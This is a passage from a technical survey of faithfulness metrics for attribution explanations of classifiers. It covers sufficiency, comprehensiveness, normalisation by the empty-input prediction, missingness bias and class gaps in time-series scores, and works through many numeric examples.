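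Sufficiency rose less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. Hsia and colleagues define it as p(rationale only) − p(full), so higher is better and the maximum is 1 − *c*. On film reviews it had little room to rise, because the classifier's confidence with only the rationale already averaged 85.8%. Its confidence on complements was 77.7%, which left much more room for comprehensiveness to rise.

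Differences in confidence, or in the use of evidence in full texts, cannot explain these gains, because the classifier handled full texts in the same way before and after. The explanations did not improve either. People want an explanation of how a model classifies ordinary texts, and the two systems behave alike on those, even though the combined system is arguably a different model whose output does change when the highlighted words are deleted.

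The experiment proves that a model's reaction to incomplete texts can produce a large gap by itself. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately built in the reaction, and ordinary training may never produce one that extreme.

### Models with nothing to learn

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) used data with no useful evidence for the labels. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as punctuation marks in random order, and gave each sequence one of two labels at random. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on 8,000 of these sequences, repeating the training with ten random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new sequences.

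Kamp and colleagues applied six attribution methods and took the single highest-scored token as the rationale. No token or position carried any information about the label, so an unbiased method should pick each about equally often. But the simplest gradient method strongly favoured certain positions with BERT, and it favoured certain punctuation marks with ModernBERT. They wanted to know whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness would show that this method was unfaithful.

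They swap the two definitions in their text, describing sufficiency as the effect of removing the top token and comprehensiveness as the effect of removing everything else. But their formulas are the standard ones from ERASER, in which low sufficiency is good. By these formulas, every method had a sufficiency within 0.07 of zero and a comprehensiveness within 0.01 of zero on the punctuation data, the only dataset for which they report the scores. The biased method scored 0.00 on both. If sufficiency is reversed so that higher is better, these scores become a perfect 1.00 for sufficiency and the worst possible 0.00 for comprehensiveness. A classifier that ignores its input gives any rationale this same pair of scores.

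Kamp and colleagues conclude that the metrics cannot detect biased explanations of a model that has failed to learn its task. They suggest using the metrics to check the model instead, because scores near zero correctly indicated that the model had learned no usable pattern.

The paper's text also describes the scores as changes in the probability of the true label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted class. If the scores did use the true label, their averages would be close to zero for any model, because the labels are random. Suppose deleting a token lowers the probability of the first class by 0.2. The drop is 0.2 if the label is the first class and −0.2 if it is the second, and these cancel out over many sequences. The near-zero averages could then hide large changes in probability from individual deletions.

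### Recent language models

The pattern that Carton and colleagues found in 2020 also appears in much larger models. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, computed both scores for five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets. These are the results for LIME on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, with sufficiency reversed so that higher is better:

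| Model | Accuracy | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Mistral and the smaller Qwen model are equally accurate, but comprehensiveness is more than four times as high for Qwen. Sufficiency again ranks the two models in the opposite order.

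Low confidence probably explains part of Mistral's result. Tropeano and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Mistral's calibration error on this dataset was 0.226. Because Mistral was right 86% of the time, it could be overconfident by at most 0.14 on average, so some of its calibration error must come from underconfidence. The larger Qwen model had a calibration error of only 0.090.

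The study was mainly about what happens when engineers make a model smaller by removing attention layers, the parts that combine information from different tokens. Removing one layer from Llama-3 barely changed its accuracy on BoolQ (from 0.821 to 0.820) or its calibration error (from 0.060 to 0.059). But LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.38 to 0.09, and its sufficiency from 0.87 to 0.65. With three layers removed, both scores were almost back at their original values.

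Tropeano and colleagues suggest that falling confidence explains some of the changes in their results. It probably doesn't explain this drop, since accuracy and calibration barely changed. The smaller model may use evidence differently or react differently to incomplete texts. The researchers also reran LIME on every version of the model, so it may have produced a worse explanation for the smaller model. Scoring the original explanations on the smaller model would show how much of the drop comes from the new explanations.

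Another of their results shows that the two metrics are limited as a check on the model. On SST-2, a two-class version of SST, Llama-2 classified 49% to 50% of reviews correctly at every stage of layer removal, no better than guessing, yet LIME's comprehensiveness ranged from −0.01 to 0.27. Explanations can therefore score well above zero even when the model hasn't learned its task. The reason may be that the model's confidence depends on something in the text that is irrelevant to the right answer.

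### When the explanation really is worse

Some differences between models seem to be differences in faithfulness. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes a test in which researchers mask the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and retrain the model on the masked texts. If accuracy drops, the tokens were important. Because the model has been trained on masked texts, the result is less likely to come from an unusual response to incomplete inputs.

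The results still depended on the model and the task. On the IMDB film reviews, accuracy fell further for an LSTM with attention than for RoBERTa, which suggests that the LSTM's explanations were more faithful. For the same LSTM, integrated gradients was the worst method on IMDB but among the best on bAbI, a set of artificial reasoning tasks. Hsia and colleagues point out that the weakness of this approach is that the retrained model is no longer the one the explanation was meant to describe.

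Researchers can test an explanation without retraining the model afterwards by planting a known signal in the training data and checking whether the explanation finds it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that Bastings and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that faithfulness depended on the model and the task. This dependence limits what the test can show, because a method that finds planted signals in one model may not find the natural signals that another model uses.

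## Normalising scores by the empty-input prediction

A raw sufficiency score is hard to interpret without knowing what the model predicts when given no text. Carton and colleagues therefore measure this default prediction for each input and place every score on a scale between the model's output on the empty input and its output on the full text.

### The calculation

For a single input, the procedure has five steps:

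1. Run the model on the full text, and note the predicted class and its probability, p(full).
2. Run the model on the empty input, and note the probability of the same class, p(empty).
3. Subtract the second probability from the first to get the null difference, which is zero if the result is negative.
4. Rescale sufficiency and comprehensiveness with the formulas below.
5. Clip the results, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

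$$\text{NullDiff} = \max\big(0,\; p(\text{full}) - p(\text{empty})\big)$$

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(\text{rationale}) - \text{Suff}(\text{empty})}{1 - \text{Suff}(\text{empty})}$$

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{Comp}(\text{rationale})}{\text{Comp}(\text{whole text})}$$

Both denominators equal the null difference. An empty rationale keeps none of the text, so its sufficiency is 1 minus the null difference. A rationale that covers the whole text leaves an empty complement, so its comprehensiveness is the null difference. Carton and colleagues chose these two reference points because no rationale should be much less sufficient than an empty one, or much more comprehensive than the entire text.

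The formula for sufficiency becomes simpler if the rationale does not raise the probability above p(full) and the default is below p(full). The max operations then have no effect:

$$\text{Suff}(\text{rationale}) = 1 - p(\text{full}) + p(\text{rationale only})$$

$$\text{Suff}(\text{empty}) = 1 - p(\text{full}) + p(\text{empty})$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels 1 − p(full), which leaves

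$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{p(\text{rationale only}) - p(\text{empty})}{p(\text{full}) - p(\text{empty})}$$

The full text raises the model's probability from p(empty) to p(full). Normalised sufficiency is the share of that increase that the rationale produces alone, and normalised comprehensiveness is the share lost when the rationale is removed. If the rationale alone raises the probability above p(full), raw and normalised sufficiency are both 1.

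The invented comment classifier from earlier gives empty text a probability of 0.97 for "no attack" and 0.03 for "attack". Suppose that an explanation method highlights a greeting in the harmless comment and an insult in the abusive one:

| | Harmless comment | Abusive comment |
|---|---|---|
| p(full) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| p(empty) | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Null difference | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| p(rationale only) | 0.975 | 0.90 |
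| p(complement only) | 0.985 | 0.20 |
| Sufficiency | 0.985 | 0.95 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.25 | 0.82 |

By raw sufficiency, the greeting is a slightly better explanation than the insult. After normalisation, the greeting accounts for 25% of a tiny increase over the empty-input prediction, while the insult accounts for 95% of a large one.

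A method that highlights nothing now gets a sufficiency of 0 on both comments, instead of 0.98 and 0.08. Its average is 0 for any mix of harmless and abusive comments, so a test set full of harmless comments no longer raises its score.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides *ERASER*'s comprehensiveness by p(full). This adjusts for the model's confidence but ignores its prediction on empty input, so the highest attainable score still depends on the class. Deleting the entire harmless comment would give a score of 0.02 / 0.99 = 0.02, while deleting the entire abusive comment would give 0.92 / 0.95 = 0.97.

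### What changed for human rationales

RoBERTa's null differences varied considerably between classes, especially in WikiAttack, FEVER and E-SNLI. Normalisation therefore changed some comparisons between classes and left others alone.

In WikiAttack, the normalised sufficiency of "no attack" rationales was far below the raw score. Carton and colleagues conclude that these rationales are barely more informative than empty ones. That is partly true by construction, because many of the rationales are empty and normalisation sets the score of an empty rationale to 0. The low score doesn't mean that the annotators were wrong, since an empty rationale scores 0 even when highlighting nothing is correct. A broken method that never highlights anything still gets the same score.

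Normalisation evened out the FEVER gap in comprehensiveness, as expected if RoBERTa predicts "supports" by default. In the earlier example, where the model's default for "supports" is 0.70, the null differences are 0.25 for the "supports" prediction and 0.65 for "refutes". If deleting the evidence lowers the two predictions by 0.15 and 0.39, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.60 for both.

After normalisation, rationales were still more comprehensive for negative reviews in Movie and for "false" answers in MultiRC. Carton and colleagues suggest that these gaps come from how the task interacts with what the model learned. Positive reviews might, for instance, contain more praise outside the highlighted passages, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

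Normalisation can also create a gap between classes. In E-SNLI, raw comprehensiveness was fairly even across classes, but the null differences were not. Two rationales with the same raw comprehensiveness of 0.50 but null differences of 0.60 and 0.95 would have normalised scores of 0.83 and 0.53. Carton and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance in E-SNLI to RoBERTa's bias towards "neutral".

Normalisation mostly removed the pattern across models in which weaker classifiers had higher sufficiency. The exception was logistic regression on SST, which got very high normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. This model was rarely confident, so its null differences were small. Suppose it gives a class a probability of 0.60 for a review and 0.52 for an empty input, a null difference of 0.08. If deleting the rationale lowers the probability to 0.53, the drop is only 0.07, but normalised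 comprehensiveness is 0.07 / 0.08 = 0.88. For a model with a null difference of 0.45, the same drop would give 0.16.

Normalising by the empty-input prediction does not credit a rationale for preventing a model's mistake. Human rationales improved RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiRC and reduced it on SST, yet their normalised sufficiency was lower on MultiRC.

### Rankings within one input

Normalisation cannot change which of two explanations of the same prediction scores higher, except by creating ties. This follows from the condition that Shanklin and colleagues set for rewriting a metric:

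$$\text{new score} = a \times \text{old score} + b, \qquad a > 0$$

Here *a* and *b* must be the same for every explanation of an input. Before clipping, the normalised scores fit this form:

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{1}{\text{NullDiff}} \times \text{Suff} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\text{NullDiff}}\Big)$$

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{1}{\text{NullDiff}} \times \text{Comp}$$

The null difference depends only on the full text and the empty input, so it is the same for every explanation of a given text. On the abusive comment, for example, normalisation multiplies every sufficiency score by 1.09 and then subtracts 0.09.

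Clipping can create ties. Suppose the model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.96 from one rationale for the harmless comment and 0.90 from another. The raw sufficiency scores are 0.97 and 0.91, but both probabilities are below the default of 0.97, so both normalised scores are 0. Similarly, two rationales tie at 1 for comprehensiveness if removing either pushes the probability below the default.

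Normalisation also cannot settle a disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because it preserves each metric's ranking. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature example, the model's rescaled score is 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one. The null difference is therefore 1, so normalising changes nothing and the two metrics still disagree.

The same reasoning applies to methods that search for the best explanation of each text. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) generates rationales with several attribution methods and keeps the one whose removal changes the model's output most. One of its measures of change uses the probability of the predicted class. Dividing that measure by the null difference would not affect which rationale is kept, because all the candidates for a text share the same denominator.

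Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tested how often a metric scores a real attribution higher than a random one for the same text. Normalised comprehensiveness did so in 39.4% of cases and normalised sufficiency in 34.9%. Chance would give 50% if there were no ties, but the test counts ties as failures, so ties from clipping may explain part of the shortfall.

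Zhao and Aletras then replaced whole-token removal with a softer method that randomly zeroes parts of each token's embedding according to its importance score. The rates rose to 52.9% and 46.2%. Both versions used the same denominator, so the improvement came from the softer removal.

### When the null difference is small

If the null difference is zero, the normalised scores are undefined. This happens when a classifier ignores its input or when the full text makes it less confident in its prediction than the empty input does. A harmless comment with a mild swear word might get 0.93 for "no attack", below the default of 0.97. The model still predicts "no attack", but the text adds no confidence for a rationale to account for. Researchers must leave such texts out or score them by some other rule. Leaving them out removes many of the predictions that depend most on the default.

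Small null differences make the scores unstable. With a null difference of 0.02, an error of 0.005 in p(rationale only) changes normalised sufficiency by

$$\frac{0.005}{0.02} = 0.25$$

Rounding a probability to two decimal places can cause an error that large. When the null difference is 0.92, the same error changes the score by only 0.005.

Clipping reduces the problem but introduces a bias. Suppose that a rationale for the harmless comment is as uninformative as the empty input, and that random variation raises its measured probability by 0.01 half the time and lowers it by 0.01 the other half. The unclipped scores are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to 0. Clipping turns the −0.5 into 0, which raises the average to 0.25, so the useless rationale appears to explain a quarter of the increase.

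Research on circuits shows how extreme such ratios can become without clipping. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is thought to perform a particular task. To test one, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with values that carry no information about the input, then measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, sets the zero point of its scale using a network with all components switched off, the counterpart of an empty input.

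Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested circuits for matching verbs to subjects. They compared two versions of a prompt, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and measured how far the model's preference for a singular or plural verb shifted between them. They then divided the circuit's shift by the full model's shift. A perfect circuit has a ratio of 1, and a circuit's unfaithfulness is the distance of its ratio from 1. Most prompts from one template had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. For that prompt, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while some larger circuits scored around 80.

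The highest values usually came from prompts on which the full model's shift was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme scores mostly reflect how the metric is defined and do not mean that the circuits failed badly.

They also found that when the shift is small, the ratio gets systematically worse as well as noisier. On such prompts, the most important connections contribute much less than usual, while the contributions of minor ones barely change. The minor connections, which the circuit leaves out, therefore make up a larger share of the total. If text classifiers behave similarly, short rationales would tend to score worse on texts with small null differences even without measurement error.

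Clipping also hides errors that produce scores above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports average ratios of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.20 for another on sentences that initially mislead readers about their grammar. Clipping would turn the 3.48 into a perfect 1, even though a circuit that reacts more than three times as strongly as the model describes the model poorly.

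The metric in *Query Circuits* (2025) penalises deviations in both directions. Applied to rationales, it would be

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{p(\text{full}) - p(\text{rationale only})}{p(\text{full}) - p(\text{empty})}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

In the film example, the model gave "positive" 0.90 for the full sentence and 0.96 for "utterly charming" alone. If the default is 0.55, normalised sufficiency is 1, but this metric gives 0.83. The lower score makes sense if an explanation should reproduce the model's output exactly, but not if the rationale only needs to provide enough support for the class.

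### Averaging over inputs

Although normalisation preserves rankings within each input, it can reverse the ranking of two methods over a whole test set. Take the harmless and the abusive comment, with null differences of 0.02 and 0.92, and suppose that showing the model only the rationale causes these drops in probability:

| | Drop, harmless | Drop, abusive | Average sufficiency | Average normalised sufficiency |
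|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.945 | 0.70 |
| Method B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.965 | 0.47 |

Method B scores higher on raw sufficiency, but method A scores higher after normalisation. For the harmless comment, method B's rationale is no better than an empty one, so its normalised score is 0, compared with 0.50 for A. For the abusive comment, B leads only slightly, with 0.95 to A's 0.89.

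Dividing by the null difference gives each text a different weight. A drop of 0.01 on the harmless comment changes the normalised score as much as a drop of 0.46 on the abusive one. This may be reasonable if both comments deserve an equally good explanation. But differences of one percentage point can then decide the comparison, even on texts that the model would classify the same way with an empty input.

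An alternative is to average first and divide afterwards:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average drop}}{\text{average null difference}}$$

For method A, the average drop is 0.055 and the average null difference is 0.47, which gives 0.88. Method B gets 0.93, so it is ahead again. The average null difference is the same for all methods tested on the same model and texts, so this ratio of means always ranks them in the same order as raw average sufficiency. Normalising this way only makes a difference when researchers compare models, classes or datasets.

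The ratio of means also gives most of the weight to texts with large null differences. In a test set with nine such harmless comments for every abusive one, the harmless comments would get only 16% of the weight, because that is their share of the total null difference. The mean of ratios would give them 90%. Method A would do better by either calculation, but by 0.04 with the ratio of means and by 0.44 with the mean of ratios.

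The order of averaging and dividing has affected published results on circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Miller and colleagues measured how strongly the circuit preferred the right name to the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The researchers who found the circuit had averaged the preferences before dividing, and reported 87%. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent.

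Wu and colleagues recommend averaging before dividing. They argue that this matches the methods that search for circuits, which also average over prompts. Their other reason applies to rationales as well as circuits, because a few texts with tiny denominators can dominate a mean of ratios. Miller and colleagues point out a risk of relying on any average. Their circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts, because values far above 100% balanced values far below it. They suggest also reporting the worst cases.

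Tiny denominators distort clipped scores less, because no text can score below 0 or above 1. But the texts' weights still differ, so a paper that reports normalised scores should explain how it averaged them. Chrysostomou and Aletras report means of the normalised scores. Averaging over several rationale lengths for the same text, as Zhao and Aletras do, avoids this problem. All the lengths share one null difference, so averaging before or after dividing gives the same result, apart from the effect of clipping.

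### Confidence still affects the score

Normalisation does not fully correct for differences in confidence. Suppose that a two-class model gives the predicted class log-odds of 2 on the full text, 1 on the rationale and 0 on the empty input. The probabilities are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and normalised sufficiency is 0.61. Temperature scaling changes this result:

| Log-odds (full, rationale, empty) | Probabilities | Normalised sufficiency | Ratio of log-odds |
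|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.73, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

In every row, the rationale provides half of the full text's log-odds. But probabilities flatten out as they approach 1, so part of the evidence is enough to bring a confident model close to its full-text probability. Normalised comprehensiveness falls instead. If the complement also has half of the log-odds, doubling the log-odds from 2 (full text), 1 (complement) and 0 (empty input) lowers it from 0.39 to 0.21.

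Computing the same ratio with log-odds avoids this problem, because multiplying the raw scores by a constant changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. It also brings the weights of different texts closer together. The null difference of the abusive comment is 46 times that of the harmless comment in probability, but about 6 times in log-odds.

However, log-odds magnify changes in probability near 0 and 1, so the ratio can depend heavily on tiny differences between very confident predictions, such as 0.999 and 0.9999. The exact cancellation also requires two classes, or a comparison between two chosen classes.

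Even the ratio of log-odds assumes that a model is miscalibrated to the same degree on full and partial inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) found that image and tabular classifiers are often badly calibrated when parts of the input are missing or altered, and proposed recalibrating them for such inputs. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for the full text, 1 for the rationale and 0 for the empty input. If the right correction halved the rationale's log-odds and left the other two unchanged, the ratio would fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

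The null difference cannot reveal such problems because it uses only the full text and the empty input. A classifier could have an unbiased default and still give strange predictions on partial texts, as Hsia and colleagues' system did on rationales and complements.

### Choosing the empty input

Carton and colleagues delete every token except the special markers, so in a single-text task the empty input is the same for all texts and each class has a fixed default. Chrysostomou and Aletras, and later Zhao and Aletras, use a zeroed-out sequence instead. If the zeros fill as many positions as the text did, the default may vary with length. *ICE* (2026) computes the same ratio as normalised sufficiency. For instruction-tuned models, it keeps the instruction and leaves the text slot empty, so the default includes any preference that the task's wording creates.

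These choices matter most when the null difference is small. Suppose the comment classifier's default for "no attack" is 0.97 with deletion and 0.95 with zeros. The greeting in the harmless comment gives a probability of 0.975 on its own, and its normalised sufficiency is 0.25 with deletion and 0.63 with zeros. For the insult, the defaults for "attack" are 0.03 and 0.05, and the score stays between 0.94 and 0.95.

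Researchers should also create the empty input with the same method they use to remove words elsewhere. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* compared deleting words with replacing them with mask tokens on E-SNLI. For one version of SHAP, masking lowered comprehensiveness from 0.664 to 0.598 and increased the drop with only the rationale present from 0.260 to 0.383. If the empty-input prediction came from deleted text and the other probabilities from masked text, the normalised score would also reflect the difference between the two methods.

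Research on prompts also gives reason to be wary of inputs that only seem empty. In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 generated meaningless inputs, and a model then scored how well each fitted a fixed answer format, "It is about" followed by a blank. "This is an example sentence." scored 0.9996, "123abc" scored 0.0267 and a row of slashes scored 0.0008. These scores are not class probabilities, but they show that a model can respond very differently to different meaningless inputs.

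*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that correcting GPT-J, an open language model, with "N/A" made it slightly more biased towards "positive", while correcting it with the same number of random English words did not. On a hate-speech task, GPT-J labelled most texts as hateful even after the "N/A" correction, and random words from the task's own texts gradually reduced the bias. Longer random sequences also worked better for longer texts. Zhao and colleagues depend less on any one input by averaging the predictions for "N/A", the mask token and an empty string.

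Random words from the task's own texts are a questionable baseline for faithfulness scores. In a collection of comments with many attacks, some of the random words would be insults. The baseline score for "attack" would then include some of the evidence that a good rationale should get credit for.

Tasks with two texts pose another problem, because researchers must decide whether the empty input keeps the question or claim. In FEVER, Carton and colleagues count the claim as part of the rationale, so an empty rationale strictly means deleting the claim as well as the passage. But a model may be able to guess the label from the claim alone. Suppose that it gives "refutes" these probabilities:

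| Input | p(refutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Claim only | 0.60 |
| Claim and highlighted evidence | 0.90 |
| Claim and full passage | 0.95 |

If the zero point is the model's prediction on a completely empty input, highlighting no evidence still earns a normalised sufficiency of 0.46, because the claim remains in the input. Using the prediction on the claim alone as the zero point lowers that score to 0, and lowers the score for the highlighted evidence from 0.92 to 0.86. Keeping the claim in the baseline is better for judging which parts of the passage mattered. Leaving it out makes sense if the explanation should also show how much the model relies on the claim.

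Filling both slots with "N/A" is a poor compromise. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that a prompt with "N/A" as both the question and the answer biased a language model towards "entailment", possibly because identical texts appear to follow from each other.

Later papers have mostly adopted the formulas unchanged, citing fairer comparisons across models, but details vary. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses a zeroed-out sequence as the empty input, then divides each normalised score by the score of a random baseline. If this division is done separately for each text, the null difference cancels out of comprehensiveness, so normalising it first has no effect apart from clipping.

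*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) prints the formula for normalised sufficiency with the rationale's own sufficiency in the denominator instead of the empty input's. For the insult in the abusive comment, the printed formula would give 0.87 / 0.05 = 17.4 instead of 0.95. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who implemented the formula as printed and clipped the result would report a perfect score of 1.

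## Class skew when part of the input is removed

A model's predictions can lean towards one class when part of the input is removed, even if its prediction on the empty input does not. Normalising by the empty-input prediction corrects for what the model predicts when no words are left, but most of the inputs used to compute a faithfulness score still contain words. If a rationale covers a quarter of the words, sufficiency is computed from that quarter alone and comprehensiveness from the other three quarters. In AOPC, only the final removal step can produce an empty input.

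Take an invented classifier that sorts brain scans into "tumour" and "healthy". It has no preference when the whole scan is black, but it leans towards "healthy" when only part of it is. An explanation method picks a rationale for one scan of each kind, and the tumour scan's rationale shows the entire tumour:

| | Tumour scan | Healthy scan |
|---|---|---|
| p(full) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| p(empty) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
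| p(rationale only) | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Sufficiency | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0 | 1 |

The null difference is 0.45 for both scans, so it does not reveal a problem. Normalisation even widens the gap between the classes, from 0.57 to the maximum of 1.

### Missingness bias

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the model's training data. A photograph with black squares is a typical example, and the model's confidence may drop because of the squares themselves rather than the loss of what they cover. Hooker and colleagues responded to this problem in 2018 with ROAR (remove and retrain), an early form of the mask-and-retrain test described above. Hase, Xie and Bansal, whose list of removal operators for text appeared earlier, named the problem in the title of their 2021 paper.

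Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that removing part of an image can bias a model towards particular classes. They blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. With half of each image missing, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network labelled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, so it seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares.

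Because of this skew, an erasure test on ResNet-50 could not distinguish LIME explanations of that model from random rankings. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. They repeated the test with LIME explanations of two other networks and with random rankings, and all four rankings changed the prediction at about the same rate. The results were different for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. Its own LIME explanations changed its predictions clearly more often than the other three rankings did.

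Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the skew by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after random removal. Let *b* be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and *a* the share after removal. Missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$\text{Missingness bias} = \sum_c a_c \ln\frac{a_c}{b_c}$$

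It is zero if the shares stay the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose that a classifier predicts "tumour" for 50% of clean scans but only 20% of scans with half their patches removed. The bias is

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} = -0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193$$

Sridhar and colleagues found this kind of skew in a vision transformer trained on brain scans. The model correctly predicted "tumour" for a complete scan and when given only some of the relevant patches. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across the dataset, removing patches pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the researchers kept the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

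The KL measure uses only the overall share of each class, so it can be zero when predictions have changed and positive when the classifier is working correctly. If removal turned every "tumour" prediction into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumour", the shares would stay at 50% and the measured bias would be zero. If ten of 100 comments count as attacks because each contains a single insult, deleting half of the words at random removes about five of the insults. A perfect classifier would then find five attacks instead of ten, and its missingness bias would be 0.017, although it classified every text correctly. To separate a skew from a real loss of evidence, researchers need cases like the brain scan, where the prediction changes although the evidence remains.

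### Class gaps in time series

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) examined how much explanation scores differ between classes. Time series are sequences of measurements, such as sensor readings. An attribution gives each time point an importance score, and the researchers "removed" a point by replacing its value.

They used the degradation score, which compares two removal orders. One starts with the most important points and the other with the least important:

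$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(p(\text{least important } i \text{ removed}) - p(\text{most important } i \text{ removed})\Big)$$

Suppose the probability of the predicted class falls to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 as the most important points are removed, but only to 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85 as the least important ones are. The differences are 0.30, 0.48 and 0.55, so the score, which is their mean, is 0.44. A score near zero means the order of removal made little difference, and a negative score means removing the supposedly unimportant points lowered the probability more.

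The degradation score combines the AOPC versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and p(full) cancels out. If both removal orders continued until nothing was left, the empty-input prediction would cancel too, because both would end with the same input. The score might therefore seem immune to class bias.

Baer and colleagues tested four datasets, three with two classes and one with seven. They trained two kinds of neural network, ResNet and InceptionTime, and applied five attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and feature occlusion. For each class, they sampled 300 series and removed up to half of the points, replacing them with values such as zeros, local averages, random noise and constants from −2 to 2.

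On FordB, one of the two-class datasets, the degradation scores for class 0 clustered around zero under every replacement strategy plotted, while those for class 1 varied widely. For class 1, the better attribution methods got clearly positive scores and plain gradients got mostly negative ones. For class 0, good and bad methods scored about the same, probably because replacing values barely changed the network's output for that class, whichever points were replaced.

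Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate certain values with certain classes. If zeros resemble class 0, replacing important points with zeros can strengthen a class 0 prediction even if the attribution is correct. Negative constants usually gave much worse class-adjusted scores than moderate positive ones, which fits this idea but is indirect evidence. Running the networks on series that contain only one constant value would test it more directly, at least for the extreme case.

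### A penalty for uneven scores

To take class gaps into account, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score:

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \alpha\,\Delta$$

For two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between the class averages. With more classes, it is half the average difference over all pairs. α sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers use α = 1. If one class averages 1 and the other 0, the overall average is 0.5, which looks moderately good. Δ is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

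With two equally large classes and α = 1, the adjusted score is just the average of the worse class. If *d* is the higher class average and *e* the lower one,

$$\frac{d+e}{2} - \frac{d-e}{2} = e$$

Since the researchers sampled the same number of series from each class, one can work backwards from the published scores to approximate class averages. These are the results for InceptionTime, explained with feature occlusion and tested with zeros as replacement values:

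| Dataset | Average DS | Lower class (adjusted score) | Higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.54 |

In all three datasets, nearly all of the average comes from one class.

Baer and colleagues also report that the replacement strategies with the highest average scores often had the largest class gaps. This is partly arithmetic, because if one class stays near zero under every strategy, the average and Δ are both half of the other class's score and must rise together. The finding is still a useful warning that a researcher who picks the replacement value with the highest average score may be picking the one that works best for a single class.

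The penalty signals a gap between classes but doesn't correct it. A class can average zero because its explanations are poor or because the network doesn't react to the replaced values, and the penalty is the same in both cases. The adjusted score still depends on the mix of classes. With class averages of 1 and 0, the adjusted score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for a balanced test set, but 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if the higher-scoring class makes up 90% of the series.

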